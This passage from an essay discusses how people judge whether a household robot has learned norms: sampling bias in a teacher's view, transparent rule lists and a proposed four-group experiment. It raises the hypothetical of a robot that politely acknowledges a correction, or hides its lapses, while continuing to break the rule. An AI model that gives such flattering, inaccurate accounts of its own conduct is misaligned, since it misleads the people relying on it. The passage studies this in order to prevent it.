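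Teachers have a further reason to overrate a robot. Casey has mostly seen it handle situations that Casey taught it about, so its record looks better than it would on a random sample of household situations. Suppose the robot follows a norm 95% of the time in situations like those Casey taught it about, and 60% of the time elsewhere. If nine in ten of the situations Casey sees are familiar to the robot, Casey will see it get 91.5% right. If a carer then takes it into a different home, where only three in ten are familiar, it will get 70.5% right, so Casey's recommendation would be misleading even though it was honest.

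It is also harder to tell whether a robot has followed a norm than whether it has succeeded at the tasks in most of these experiments. People can see a correct forecast or a correctly chosen box. But if Casey finds the mug still on the desk, the robot may have respected the rule or may never have entered the room. A robot could therefore follow a rule for months without anyone noticing, then lose people's trust with one visible lapse.

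A robot can help by showing what it has learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) finds three possible benefits in recent studies: people teach better because they can concentrate on what the robot hasn't understood, they trust it more, and the two adapt to each other. For norms, the robot could keep a simple list that Casey can open, showing each rule, the words used to teach it, and the occasions when the robot followed or broke it. The list should include the lapses, because leaving them out would make the robot look more reliable than it is. An occasional remark such as "I left the mug because it's Casey's" would also help.

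Casey can also test the robot directly by leaving the mug on the table and asking the robot to clear up. This takes a minute, and Casey would learn more from it than from any apology. Casey could put out a plate of their own as well, to see whether the robot learned the rule about Casey's things or only a rule about one mug.

How people judge a robot's learning without such help is poorly understood. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, point out that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how people infer, from watching an agent, that it is learning. They also note that the usual experiments mix watching with teaching, and someone who is teaching already has expectations about what the robot will do.

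The studies of apologies and promises have a similar gap. They test replies to mistakes, mostly in virtual tasks that end within an hour, and none separates acknowledging a norm correction from following it. An experiment could separate the two with four groups of people, who would all correct the same robot for breaking the same household rule. The robot would acknowledge the correction in two groups and say nothing in the other two. Within each pair, it would follow the rule from then on in one group and keep breaking it in the other. The researchers would measure trust right after the correction and again a week later.

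If people trusted the polite robot more after a week even though it kept breaking the rule, its politeness would be harmful. Designers can prevent the worst case without waiting for that result. The robot's software can save the rule, read it back from memory, and only then let the robot say that it will remember. If saving fails, the robot should say so: "I've stopped, but I couldn't save that, so please tell me again tomorrow." After hearing this, Casey would rightly trust it less.
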